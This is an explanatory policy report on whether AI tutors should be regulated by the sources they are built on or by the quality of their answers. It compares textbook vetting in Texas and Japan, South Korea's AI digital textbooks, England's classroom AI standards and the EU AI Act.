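# Regulating AI tutors by the sources they are built on or by the quality of their answers

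## What an AI tutor is made of and where oversight can start

An AI tutor is software that teaches, coaches or gives feedback to students in conversation. Its replies come from a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Khanmigo, from the online-lessons nonprofit Khan Academy, is one of the best known. To decide which of these products need scrutiny, a regulator or school district can ask where a tutor's material came from, or it can test the tutor's answers and measure what students learn.

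In the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of 15-year-old students in OECD countries reported using AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. That figure covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as purpose-made tutors. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND found that 62% of US middle school, high school and college students used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% in May.

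### One question, layer by layer

Suppose a twelve-year-old asks an AI tutor why 1/2 + 1/3 isn't 2/5. The pupil has added the tops and the bottoms separately, a common mistake. The right answer is 5/6.

The reply depends partly on work done months earlier to train the tutor's base model, a general-purpose language model that usually comes from another company. The developer of that model fed it an enormous body of text, the training data, and adjusted billions of internal numbers until the model predicted the text well. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the training data for this current model contained more than 10 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler gathered between about 2013 and May 2026, and material from partner organisations.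 OpenAI also used conversations from its own products, subject to users' settings, and synthetic text from its earlier models.

The training text almost certainly includes thousands of sound explanations of common denominators, and some forum posts where somebody adds the tops and the bottoms and nobody corrects the mistake. OpenAI filtered the text for quality and safety, but no one could have read it all. After training, the model keeps only its adjusted numbers and does not look anything up in the text, so no one can simply point to the page behind a given sentence about fractions.

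Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training that changes how a model behaves. Google fine-tuned a model called LearnLM for teaching and, with the British maths platform Eedi, tried it on 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. The two organisations describe the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Universities can fine-tune models too. For PeteChat, the subject of *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026), university staff tuned an open model from the Llama-3 family on roughly 1,000 question-and-answer examples and ran it on the university's own computers. Fine-tuning might lead a model to ask the pupil with the fractions which is bigger, a half or a third, instead of replying "5/6" with the working. Since the LearnLM trial began, Google has folded that model's teaching abilities into its general Gemini models, so the line between this layer and the one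 beneath it also shifts.

The remaining steps happen in the seconds after the pupil sends a question. Before passing the question to the model, the tutor company's software first attaches a block of written instructions, the system prompt, which the pupil normally never sees. In its prompt, Eedi instructed the model to write short messages in British English, use a Socratic style (leading the pupil with questions), and ask one question at a time. The prompt ended with the line "Do not give the student the answer." Eedi also instructed the model to use a human first name and never use the words "bot" or "AI", though a human tutor checked every message.

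Instructions alone can do much to turn a general chatbot into a tutor. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's tutoring mode launched as a set of custom instructions, written with teachers and other experts, on top of the ordinary model. Students could switch it off mid-conversation. OpenAI accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" so that it could revise the instructions quickly, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. But models do not always follow their instructions. According to AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*, early Khanmigo prompts relied on capital letters and warnings that the "fate of the world depends on you not giving the answer".

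The software may also fetch reference material, which is called retrieval. It usually compares the pupil's question with passages in a document store and adds the closest matches to the prompt, so that the model can use the relevant textbook page in its reply. The programming tutor in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) works this way, and its store holds only authorised course material.

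Eedi had a simpler lookup. Its bank of more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions links every wrong option to a specific misconception, so the platform could give the model the question, the pupil's wrong choice and a note explaining the error. If the pupil chose 2/5, for example, the model would receive a note that the pupil had added the denominators.

Filters come last, although some act on the question before the model receives it. *EduGuard* (2026) describes a programming tutor that sorts each request by type and flags phrases such as "give me the final answer", then checks the draft reply for unsupported claims and for giving away the solution. Khanmigo sends calculations to an ordinary calculator program and feeds the result back into the conversation, which matters for fractions. Khan Academy also runs moderation software that emails an alert when an exchange looks unsafe.

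Eedi used seventeen human tutors as its filter. They reviewed 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted, sent 74.4% of them unchanged, and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. They stepped in most often because of pace, when the questions went on after the pupil had lost patience. After these steps, the pupil reads something like "Good try. Are halves and thirds the same size of piece?"

### Who controls which layer

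| Layer | What it contributes to the fractions reply | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its training data | General command of English and arithmetic | Model developer, such as OpenAI or Google |
| Fine-tuning | A habit of asking before telling | Model developer, sometimes the tutor company or a university |
| Instructions | The rule against giving away 5/6 | Tutor company |
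| Retrieval | The textbook page, or the note on the misconception | Tutor company, sometimes the teacher or school |
| Filters | A check on the sum and on the tone | Tutor company, on top of the developer's own safeguards |

Most tutor companies rent the base model and control only the later layers, mostly because of cost. Khanmigo runs on OpenAI's models, and so do the course-aware programming tutor and the tutor in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose makers added the practice problem, the answer key and a ban on direct answers. Bellwether (2025), an education nonprofit, cites a catalogue of more than 300 AI education tools, and few of the firms behind them could assemble trillions of words and the computers to train on them. Even PeteChat, which doesn't rent its model, started from one that somebody else had trained.

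A company in this position cannot check which sources its own product is built on. In its summary, OpenAI describes the websites it crawled by category and does not list their addresses. Google does much the same for its Gemma 4 model, and AIAL's *Gemma 4*, a scored assessment of Google's summary, deducts points mainly for that vagueness. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards still make the company, as the supplier that deals with the school, responsible for assurance, even on points that only a firm further up the supply chain can meet.

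### Provenance, control and triggers

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, how it has changed and on what terms others may use it. A controlled source is material that a named body has chosen, checked and can change, such as an approved textbook. Good provenance does not make a source controlled. A developer could log the address and date of every web page it collected and still not know whether the pages explain fractions correctly. Automated filtering does not make a source controlled either, because it removes some bad pages without anyone checking the rest. Eedi's question bank does look like a controlled source, since the company owns it and can correct its entries.

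A trigger is the fact about a product that sets off a legal duty, such as review, testing or a ban. A source-based trigger depends on whether the tutor's training or retrieval sources are controlled. An output-based trigger depends on how the tutor's answers score under output evaluation, meaning tests of their accuracy, safety and teaching quality. A tutor that sets off a trigger needs a closer look but has not yet failed anything.

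Authorities can also choose other triggers, such as a pupil's stage of schooling. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* describes New York City's one-year moratorium on student-facing AI, which covers elementary and middle schools regardless of a tool's sources or answers.

### Review the sources or judge the results

On one view, a tutor that draws on unvetted material needs review before any pupil uses it. When a New Zealand minister proposed an AI tutor for every student, MacCallum and Parsons (2024) argued in *AI tutors could be coming to the classroom* that language models depend on data that may be wrong or biased, and that nothing in the technology validates what goes in or comes out. They also asked who has the right to hold and use Māori and Pacific knowledge. Testing answers would do little to address that concern, since a correct answer can still rest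 on knowledge that its owners never agreed to share.

There is also a practical reason to start with sources. A reviewer can read a textbook or a document store before term begins, but can only sample a tutor's answers, because the next pupil will phrase the question differently. Schools already struggle with unvetted material. Teachers spend 7 to 12 hours a week searching for or making resources outside the approved curriculum, according to eSchool News' *AI in education needs more than innovation* (2025), and a tutor that improvises from open web text could add much more unvetted material.

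Some developers make a version of this argument for their own products. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan dismisses many rival tools as little more than wrappers around large models and says that AI works far better when paired with expert human-made content. Khan Academy, which Khan founded, owns a large library of such content, so it has an interest in the claim.

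The opposing view is that only a tutor's answers and their effects matter. The pupil learning fractions sees the tutor's reply, never its training data. Good sources don't guarantee a clear explanation of common denominators, and a tutor built on questionable ones can still explain them well. Cynthia Marten, Delaware's education secretary, told a US Senate hearing in June 2026 that schools should "judge AI by outcomes rather than hype", as Education Week (2026) reported. At the same hearing Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, argued that whether a tool improves student outcomes matters more than whether it uses AI, according to the consultancy Whiteboard Advisors. Neither witness is on record there as opposing checks on sources; they were criticising hype and consumer products designed to keep people using them. But if outcomes are what matter, it is hard to justify holding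 a tutor back because of its sources alone.

Supporters of each approach have noticed a weakness in it. MacCallum and Parsons doubt the usual remedy for unvetted data, a "walled garden" of curated material, because it lets the supplier choose the content. They point out that Pearson, a publisher selling chatbots on this model, apologised in 2017 for a medical textbook that critics considered racist. On the other side, according to a commentary in Whiteboard Advisors' *What We're Reading* (2026), there was not yet a single high-quality causal study of AI's long-term effects on learning, which makes it hard to judge tutors by outcomes. Good output also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a tutor may explain fractions flawlessly and leave the pupil unable to add two of them in a test.

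Much of this dispute is empirical. Checking sources would be an easy way to spot problems early if uncontrolled sources reliably produced bad answers, but it would be unnecessary if tests caught those answers quickly and thoroughly. Neither finding would settle who owns knowledge or who gets to decide what children learn from.

### Training data and retrieval as separate triggers

Whether a source-based rule covers an AI tutor can depend on the tutor's training data or on its retrieval store. Legislators could easily write "the sources of an AI tutor" and mean either, but the two rules would cover very different products.

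A review trigger based on training data would cover every tutor that runs on GPT-6 Astra, however carefully the tutor's maker chose the textbook added to it, because the model was trained on Common Crawl and thirteen years of crawled web pages. It would also cover tutors built on Gemma 4, as well as PeteChat, whose thousand curated examples do not change what its Llama model learned before. Nearly every tutor on the market would be covered, so the rule would amount to "review all AI tutors". That is a defensible policy, but it does not help a regulator decide which tutor to look at first. A tutor company could also do little in response except find or train a different base model.

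A publisher is unlikely to get a fluent chatbot by training only on approved books. MacCallum and Parsons report Pearson's claim that the AI it added to 50 textbooks was trained only on the contents of those books. Fifty long textbooks contain perhaps 20 million words, and OpenAI used several hundred thousand times as much text. Such products therefore probably use an ordinary base model and restrict only the texts it retrieves from.

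A retrieval trigger would cover a tutor that searched the open web for each question, but not the course-aware programming tutor, which uses an authorised store. Inspectors could read the documents in the store, and companies could log which passages went into each reply. A firm that failed inspection could replace the documents without changing the model.

A rule based on whether a tutor's documents are controlled also has gaps. OpenAI's study mode, as launched, was a set of instructions on an ordinary model. A tutor like that may have no document store, and a carelessly worded rule would exempt it for having no uncontrolled documents, even though it relies entirely on uncontrolled training data. The drafters would have to treat a missing store as an uncontrolled one. They would also have to decide how to treat mixed stores. The system in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026)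 retrieves from lecture slides, exercises and solutions, but also from archives of forum questions and answers, which a course team may or may not have checked.

The makers of that same system built two tutors on it with identical course materials. One refuses to help until the student has improved a vague question, and the other answers with open-ended questions. A regulator applying either form of source rule would have to treat them as the same product.

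Controlled material can also change how pupils behave. *Khanmigo*, a review by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, warns that people trust Khan Academy's library and are therefore less likely to check the answers of a chatbot built into it. A regulator who allowed a tutor because it used an approved textbook would give the tutor some of the textbook's authority, so it matters how much checking that approval involved.

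## How school systems vet textbooks

Approved textbooks are the usual example of a controlled source, and approval can involve a great deal of checking. Texas runs a state review that ends in a public vote. In Japan, schools cannot use a book as a textbook without national authorisation. EdReports, an American nonprofit, publishes reviews that any school district can consult, though they have no legal force.

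### From submission to classroom

In Texas, the state's education department, the Texas Education Agency, runs the review, and the elected State Board of Education makes the decision. The agency's *Request for Instructional Materials (RFIM) IMRA Cycle 2026* (2025) opened the latest round on September 24, 2025, for mathematics, reading, fine arts and career courses. Publishers pay their own costs and must check their material for errors before submitting it. The board can also vote to review a product whose publisher never applied.

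Two groups of reviewers then read the material. Quality reviewers, mostly experienced teachers, school staff and professors, score it against a rubric and check that it covers the state's curriculum standards. Suitability reviewers look for content the state prohibits and, in most subjects, for evidence that the material promotes patriotism and the free enterprise system. Under the Texas Education Agency's *State Review and Approval of Instructional Materials* (2026), a suitability reviewer only has to live in Texas, and each three-person panel must reflect the political affiliation of the board's members.

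To be approved, a full course in a core subject must cover every standard for its grade, contain no factual errors, pass the suitability rubric and meet rules on disability access. Only early-grade phonics has a minimum score for teaching quality, so a dull maths book can pass if it meets these requirements.

Any Texas resident can report an error during the public comment period, which ran from May to August in 2026. The publisher must correct each reported error or contest it with evidence. The Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval (IMRA) Process* (2026) sets out 58 steps, including several rounds of appeal and a chance for a publisher facing rejection to revise its material first. The board votes in November. Districts can buy approved material with dedicated state money but may not buy or use anything on the board's list of rejected material.

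The agency then checks that publishers made the changes they promised, which some evidently don't. The Texas State Board of Education's *June 23, 2026 Committee of the Full Board Item 1* (2026) contains a motion giving publishers until July 31 at the latest to finish outstanding corrections and fix any errors they introduced while making them.

In Japan, private publishers write textbooks using the national curriculum and official authorisation standards, then apply to the education ministry (MEXT) for authorisation, according to MEXT's *Procedures up to the Use of Textbooks*. Ministry examiners read each book, with outside specialists where the subject needs them, and an advisory council judges it based on their findings. According to the *Textbook Examination Procedure* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the aim is for textbooks to be objective, impartial and educationally sound.

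The council judges a textbook partly by counting its unsuitable passages. In MEXT's *（改正案）教科用図書検定審査要項* (2020), a draft revision of the examination rules, examiners list every such passage. A book with none passes, and a book with 100 or more per 100 pages fails. For a book in between, the publisher revises the text and submits it again. A book can also fail if it doesn't fit the goals of education law and the curriculum. Publishers can object to individual findings, and if a book is about to fail, its publisher is told the reasons in advance and can contest them. These steps appear in MEXT's *教科用図書検定規則実施細則の改正の概要（報告）* (2026), which moved the filing online from April 2026.

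Authorisation matters more in Japan than in Texas, because Japanese elementary and junior high schools must by law use authorised textbooks. MEXT's *Textbooks* states that high schools may use other books only in special circumstances, such as when no suitable textbook exists. According to *Japan's Textbook Screening and History Textbook Controversies*, local boards of education, rather than the ministry, choose among the authorised books for public elementary and junior high schools, while high schools and private schools choose for themselves.

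EdReports started in 2015 with 87 reviews of maths materials for kindergarten to eighth grade. It has since published more than 1,000 reviews and spends about 100 hours on each. Its reviewers are trained educators who check whether the material covers the curriculum standards in a sensible order and in enough depth, and they cite examples from it as evidence. Reviews go through stages called gateways, and a programme that does badly on alignment with the standards does not get a score for usability. EdReports cannot approve or ban materials or make a publisher correct them, and districts are free to ignore its reviews.

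### How far reviewers look behind the page

In all three systems, reviewers judge the finished material. Texas also requires a publisher to confirm that no current agency employee wrote or contributed to the product, list its political donations to board members over the previous four years, and log every contact with the board. Before signing a contract, the agency checks the firm's tax status, whether it does business with Iran or Sudan, and whether it boycotts Israel or energy companies. These checks guard against corruption and enforce the state's policies on contractors, but they don't assess the quality of the material.

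Japan goes somewhat further. MEXT's *検定における申請図書等の取扱いについて（取扱要領）* (2023) requires a signed pledge, a list of sources and a list of everyone who worked on the writing and editing. The source list is a modest provenance record that an examiner could use to check a quotation or graph against the original. It presumably covers what the book reproduces, but little of what its writers learned from.

Textbook reviewers in Austin or Tokyo judge the words that will reach the pupil. They do not ask what an author has read over a lifetime, or reject a good manuscript because the author once picked up some bad history from a website. An AI model's training data is closer to an author's education than to a book's bibliography, so a rule triggered by training data would be new in school vetting. A rule triggered by the tutor's output would be closer to existing practice.

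Textbook vetting isn't an exact precedent for an output-based trigger either, because bad scores don't set off the reviews. In Japan, a review starts because a publisher wants schools to adopt a book as a textbook. In Texas, it usually starts with an application, though the agency also looks at which products sell most. A regulator who copied this would review every AI tutor that schools wanted to use for core teaching, whatever its sources and however well it scored. Textbook reviewers also don't measure learning outcomes, and none of the 58 steps in Texas is a trial with pupils.

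Supporters of source rules can reply that textbook reviewers are able to ignore a book's author because they can read the whole book before approving it. With an AI tutor, the closest thing to a page that reviewers can read in advance is the document store. This is a good argument for a retrieval trigger, as long as nobody treats approval of the documents as approval of the tutor's replies. It does not support a training-data trigger, because nobody can read the training data in advance either.

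### Why reading works for a book

When textbook review works, it is because the text is fixed, reviewers can read all of it before any pupil sees it, and every pupil gets the same text. The Texas rules protect each of these conditions. Content must stay unchanged throughout the approval process, and publishers may not host it on a service that allows editing, such as Google Drive. Reviewers get every component, including the answer keys. Publishers may offer an approved product in another format only if the content is identical.

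Texas has already had to deal with adaptive software, which picks each pupil's next exercise based on their earlier answers. Such software is awkward to review because two pupils may never see the same sequence. The agency therefore makes the publisher open the full item bank, so that reviewers can read every question without having to answer others first. This works because all the exercises exist before the review starts. Eedi could submit its question bank this way, but not the messages that LearnLM drafted in the UK trial, because each one responded to what a particular pupil had just typed.

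An AI tutor's replies therefore meet none of the four conditions. The tutor can word its answer to the same question differently from one day to the next, and there is never a complete set of replies to review, before term or later. Two pupils may get different explanations of common denominators, one of them wrong, and the teacher may never find out. When a textbook contains a mistake, the whole class sees it, so one pupil can point it out and the teacher can correct it for everyone at once.

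A university that runs its own open model, as PeteChat's does, can keep the model from changing. A tutor company that rents its base model may have to accept the developer's updates, so retesting after a model change is an important part of evaluating its answers. In Texas, a publisher that wants to change approved content must explain why in writing, the agency posts the proposal for at least 30 days, and the board must approve the change before schools get it. The rule also covers internet products "for which all users receive the same updates". That wording fits a revised e-book, but it is hard to say how it would apply to a product that writes something new for each user.

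### South Korea's AI digital textbooks

South Korea tried harder than any other country to fit AI software into textbook approval. Its education ministry planned "AI digital textbooks", programs that would analyse each pupil's work, adjust the exercises and give individual help. In November 2024 it announced that 76 of them, covering mathematics, English and computing, had passed its screening for use from March 2025. The ministry intended to make them compulsory in the first grades that received them.

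Teachers' unions, many parents and the Democratic Party, which controlled the National Assembly, argued that the ministry was moving too fast, that nobody had shown the products improved learning, and that children would spend more time on screens while companies collected their data. In December 2024 the assembly passed a bill to remove the products' textbook status. The acting president vetoed it in January 2025. The ministry meanwhile made adoption voluntary for the first year, and only about a third of schools signed up.

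The Democratic Party's candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidency in June 2025, and on August 4 the assembly passed a new version of the bill. The amended law limits textbooks to printed books and e-books. It classes AI learning software as supplementary material, which schools may choose to use. The products had been in classrooms as textbooks for one term.

The dispute was over whether software whose effect on learning was unproven should have textbook status, which brings compulsory use and public money. No examiner had withdrawn approval, and the amendment didn't rest on a finding that any product was inaccurate. The screening was never designed to settle this dispute. That gap is tolerable for printed textbooks, because schools have long experience of what such books do. The legislators also separated fixed texts, including e-books, from software that responds to the pupil, which is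 roughly where the conditions for textbook review stop holding.

### AI features in curricula that schools already use

In the United States, AI has mostly entered teaching materials without a decision of that kind, through additions to products that schools had already bought. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (September 2026) examined four large publishers, three mid-sized publishers and three digital-first companies. EdReports read only what the companies had made public and tested no products, so the brief is evidence about disclosure and cannot show whether the tools work.

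Only one of the ten companies cited third-party evidence that its AI tool improved student outcomes. Several others cited research on the older product the AI feature was added to, often from before the feature existed, and some put that research on the feature's own marketing page. Ten companies is a small sample, and a tool may help pupils before anyone has studied it. In *Study*, a report for the news site EdSurge, Apfel quotes Sara Kloek of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, making roughly this point, that for some vendors the research "just may not be there yet". Still, a district that wanted to choose a tool based on student outcomes would have had very little evidence to use.

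A district that wanted to choose AI tutors by their sources would have had even less information. None of the companies in the scan that make tutoring and writing tools clearly disclosed the underlying model on its website. EdReports identified two of the models through outside searches. Schools are also least likely to vet these products, because pupils often use them free or families buy them directly.

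EdReports found no review of AI features comparable to its own curriculum reviews, and it has not decided how far its criteria can apply to those features. Content that a tool generates or adapts during a lesson is hard to judge with methods built for fixed materials. For example, a good practice problem may come a month too early in the course. Common Sense Media had rated more than 2,800 education products for their learning potential, but in January 2026 it paused that work to focus on the risks AI products pose to children. That leaves schools with more help judging safety than teaching quality.

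Such additions also undo part of the original vetting, since a maths programme could gain a chatbot the year after a state approved it. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, said that in the worst case "quality assurance at adoption no longer guarantees quality at instruction". Matt Moyer, the principal of an elementary school in Pennsylvania, told Apfel that some tools the school already used had AI built in and that nobody had told the staff.

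### Missed errors, delay and politics

Review misses many problems even in fixed texts. In November 2024 the Texas board narrowly approved Bluebonnet Learning, a reading and maths curriculum that the Texas Education Agency had developed with state money. Fourteen months later, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the curriculum needed about 4,200 corrections. Many were typos and wrong page numbers, but 547 were requests to replace images that had licensing problems. Teachers had separately complained of missing pages and incorrect answer keys. About a quarter of the state's districts had said they were using at least part of the reading curriculum, which covered some 400,000 students.

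The images are a good reason to check sources. Someone who reads a page for accuracy and suitability cannot see that a photograph lacks a licence, whereas a provenance record for each image would probably have exposed the problem. But the problem was one of rights, and the pictures may have been fine for teaching. The case also shows the risk of an authority reviewing its own work. Texas bars current agency employees from writing the materials it reviews, but the rule exempts the agency's own open materials.

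In June 2026 The Texas Tribune put the cost of the corrections at up to $8.4 million, to print and ship new copies and dispose of the old ones. The agency fired the vendor it held responsible and changed its contracts to make vendors pay for such errors in future.

Agency officials defended the process. "I think there's going to be corrections," said Colin Dempsey, who helps run the review. "That's why we have this process." A spokesman told The Texas Tribune in February 2026 that the 4,200 changes included improvements that teachers had suggested, and that the board has to approve each edit individually. Bluebonnet also has more than 2,100 components, far more than its rivals. Four other publishers requested a total of 16 corrections at about the same time. Bluebonnet looks like an outlier by comparison, but reviewers may have checked the others less closely.

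Dempsey has a point, and it favours books over AI tutors. Because the text was fixed, people could find the mistakes, count them, argue over them in public and then correct them everywhere. The Texas State Board of Education approved the changes by nine votes to six, and the digital versions had to match within 30 days, according to its minutes (2026). If an AI tutor gave 400,000 students a faulty explanation, the only record would be its logs, and the next student might get a different error.

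Textbook review is slow. The Texas round that opened in September 2025 reached a vote in November 2026, and the approved products can enter classrooms in the 2027–28 school year, nearly two years after the round opened. In Japan, the textbooks that the ministry approved in April 2005 were for use a year later. Corrections are slow too. Fifteen months passed between Bluebonnet's approval and the vote to fix it. Much of the delay comes from things that people value, such as months of public comment and the publishers' right to appeal. The delay matters less for a textbook, which stays in use for years, but a two-year review of an AI tutor would probably end with the approval of a product that no longer existed.

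Politics also affects which textbooks are approved. In 2023 the Republican-controlled Texas board approved only five of twelve proposed science textbooks for eighth grade. *Texas board rejects many science textbooks over climate change messaging* (Douglas and Vu, 2023) reported that the board had rejected most of those that covered climate science. When Japan approved a history textbook that critics accused of glossing over the country's wartime aggression, the Chinese ambassador protested the same day (The Japan Times, 2005). Criteria such as "suitable" and "impartial" leave room for political influence, even with an expert panel. In November 2026 the Texas board approved two sets of fine arts materials that the state's education commissioner had not recommended, after music teachers spoke up for them, according to Teach the Vote's *SBOE wraps up 2026 with action on instructional materials,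 mathematics standards* (2026).

The usual defence is that somebody has to decide what children learn from, and an elected board does so openly, with public hearings and recorded votes. Voters can also replace its members, as Texans have just done. In January 2027 Democrats will hold a majority on the Texas board for the first time since 1994. Edison (2026), in *Texas Dems could revisit divisive social studies, reading lessons*, expects the contested reading and history material to depend on who leads the new board and how its members agree to work. If Texas allowed only AI tutors that drew on approved textbooks, the tutors' answers on those subjects could change with the board.

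## What current and proposed rules for AI tutors check

England and the European Union have written rules for AI in education that are separate from any textbook approval, and American groups have drafted others. These rules usually cover a tutor because schools or pupils use it, or because of the job it does in schools. A tutor's sources and the quality of its answers seldom decide whether a rule applies, though some rules require checks on them once it does.

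### England's standards for classroom AI

The Department for Education published its first expectations for generative AI products in January 2025. That version concentrated on results, such as keeping pupils from harmful content, and let companies decide how to achieve them. A year later the department expanded the document and renamed it as standards, which prescribe much more about how a tutor should behave.

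The standards cover generative AI that companies deploy, market or make accessible for use in educational settings. A supplier picks its product's purpose from a list that includes lesson planning, marking, research help and administration. Personal tutors and chatbots share one entry, "digital assistant". Some duties, such as security and data protection, apply to every product, but those on filtering, mental health and children's development apply only to products that learners use. The supplier of a program that drafts worksheets for teachers therefore has far fewer duties than the supplier of one that talks to pupils.

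A tutor used by pupils must have a filter that works throughout the conversation, adjusts to the pupil's age and needs, and catches banned material in other languages, images and misspelled words. The company must log what pupils type and what the tutor replies. The software must alert a supervisor at the school if a pupil looks for harmful content, and must recognise signs of distress, such as sudden bursts of use at night.

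Companies must also test new versions and new models before releasing them. A firm that rents its base model from a company such as OpenAI or Google therefore has reason to test its own product again when that company updates the model. The department asks for "sufficient" testing with a realistic range of users, including children, but doesn't say how many conversations would be enough.

The most specific rules concern how much help a tutor gives. By default, it should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints or partial steps, ask the pupil to try something, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. A pupil who answers 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 has made an attempt, so the tutor could ask which piece is bigger, then suggest sixths, and eventually show the working. The tutor should also detect when a pupil is getting it to do the thinking,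 such as by pasting text into an answer box, and report this to teachers.

A tester could check most of this by holding scripted conversations with the tutor, without knowing anything about its training data. But the rule governs only the order in which the tutor gives help, so a tutor that gave a misleading hint and then a wrong solution would still satisfy it.

Some of the tutors in earlier sections would need changes to comply. When OpenAI's study mode launched, students could switch it off in the middle of a conversation. The department expects some friction, or a teacher's approval, before a pupil moves from coaching to full solutions. Eedi told LearnLM to use a human first name. Under the standards, companies should now avoid names that suggest a person, and even phrases such as "I think", outside short role-play exercises. Eedi ran its trial before the department added these rules,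 and a human tutor checked every message, so its choice is easier to defend than it would be in an unsupervised product.

The department also treats some common chatbot behaviours as manipulation, including flattery and steering pupils towards paid features. It says products should have default time limits. When a pupil reaches a hard limit, the session ends, and only a teacher or administrator can reopen it.

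### Sources, accuracy and learning in the English standards

The standards limit what classroom data can be used to train models, but they don't cover the data the tutor's own model was trained on or the documents it retrieves. A company may not use pupils' or teachers' work to train a model commercially without permission from the copyright owner, or from a parent or guardian if the owner is a child. It also needs a lawful basis for using personal data.

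The Online Safety Act 2023, a general law, is the one English rule that can apply to an AI tutor because of the sources it uses. According to the standards, the Act applies to generative AI services that search live websites to provide results, as well as to services that let users share content with one another. Services in either group must assess the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children. They must also use strong age checks to keep children away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

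The first of these conditions works much like a retrieval trigger. A fractions tutor that looked up web pages for each question would fall under the Act, while one that drew only on Eedi's question bank would not, unless pupils could also use it to share content. The condition is narrower than "uncontrolled sources", though, because a tutor that searched unchecked forum posts copied into the company's own document store would not be searching live websites. The Act is also aimed at harm, so it does not address a web page that explains common denominators badly.

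The standards have no section on factual accuracy, but two general expectations come close to covering it. A product should "consistently perform as intended", and it should not show absolute or unjustified confidence, which would presumably count against a tutor that insisted on a wrong sum. Neither expectation has a pass mark, so two companies could interpret the first very differently, and a regulator would have no set threshold for acting on a tutor's error rate.

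The department addresses learning mainly through what companies say about their products. Suppliers should not exaggerate the impact of their tools, should back any claims with robust and transparent evidence, and should show that the product meets its stated purpose. Read strictly, the last requirement means that a company whose product is meant to teach fractions would have to show that pupils learn fractions. But the department doesn't ask for a trial or name any other method, and a company can make the requirement easier to meet by stating a vaguer purpose, such as supporting practice.

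The standards also say developers should publish a child-development impact plan, including the measures they will use and when they will review them, and have experts monitor the effects on learners over time. These requirements are the closest the standards come to checking learning outcomes. When a school buys the product, it can inspect the plan but not the results of later monitoring.

### From guidance to certification

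The standards are guidance. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*, a minister said the department was encouraging industry to comply and considering a consultation on certification. During debate on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, the government had turned down amendments that would have set clear standards for classroom technology, according to *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* by 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online. The charity complained that the government had promised only to "consider consulting".

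Ministers have since moved some way towards the campaigners' position. In October 2026 they announced a certification scheme but did not make clear whether companies would have to take part (Kenney, 2026, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*). The consultation, "Introducing an EdTech and AI product safety certification scheme", followed on November 10. The Department for Education says the aim is to assure the safety of these products in England.

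The department would run the scheme itself, and participation would be voluntary at first. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies sign up. Certification would focus on whether products meet safety requirements. It would group AI tutoring tools with other school software, including platforms for pupils with special educational needs, web filters and the management information systems that hold school records. Many of these products generate no text.

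Lucas traces the proposal to a report in which the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found recurring compliance gaps among education technology companies. The plans would also require companies to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

The value of a certificate would depend on what the certifiers check. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told a parliamentary committee that existing assurance relies on documents and doesn't test whether systems operate safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits of how the systems behave. The January standards could support certification based on documents or on testing. A certifier could ask a tutor company for its risk assessment and its policy on hints, or could pose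 as a twelve-year-old and ask the tutor for the answer fifteen times. Testing takes longer but catches more, because a model can fail to follow a well-written instruction.

Before the consultation opened, Oxford researchers and the department collected real examples of products meeting or missing the standards. The *Call for Submissions* from AI in Education at Oxford University ran from mid-September to mid-October 2026, with the examples due to appear online in November. Two certifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same chat if they disagree about, say, what counts as a genuine attempt by a pupil, and a shared set of examples could help them agree.

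A scheme that the department runs in-house also raises the problem Texas had with Bluebonnet Learning, where the agency that developed the curriculum also ran its review. England's education department is developing AI tutors with companies it has chosen. If those tutors went through the scheme, the department would be certifying products it had helped create, and its own programme would depend on the result.

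### The EU's test of intended purpose

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by what their makers intend them to do. Its heaviest duties, short of an outright ban, fall on "high-risk" systems, and education is on the list of high-risk areas. There, the category covers four purposes:

- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what the student does next
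- judging what level of education someone should receive
- watching for cheating in tests

An AI tutor could fall on either side of this line. A program that only answered questions about fractions would arguably fall outside it. One that graded each answer and used the grades to choose the next exercise would probably fall inside, because it would be evaluating learning and steering it. Many tutors do something in between, such as replying "not quite, look at the denominators again." That reply judges an answer, but whether it evaluates a learning outcome is a legal question.

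Under the Act, intended purpose means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. That gives a company some influence over its own classification, since it can market the product as a study aid and not mention assessment. The Act limits this influence. A company may argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles individuals, as a tutor that tracks each pupil's weaknesses may well do. And a school that uses a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose, such as grading coursework, can itself take on the provider's duties.

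Under the EU AI Act, a provider that has trained a high-risk system on data must document where the data came from, examine it for likely biases and look for gaps. It must also manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A firm that rents its base model would struggle to meet the data requirements. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and give documentation to the companies that build on those models.

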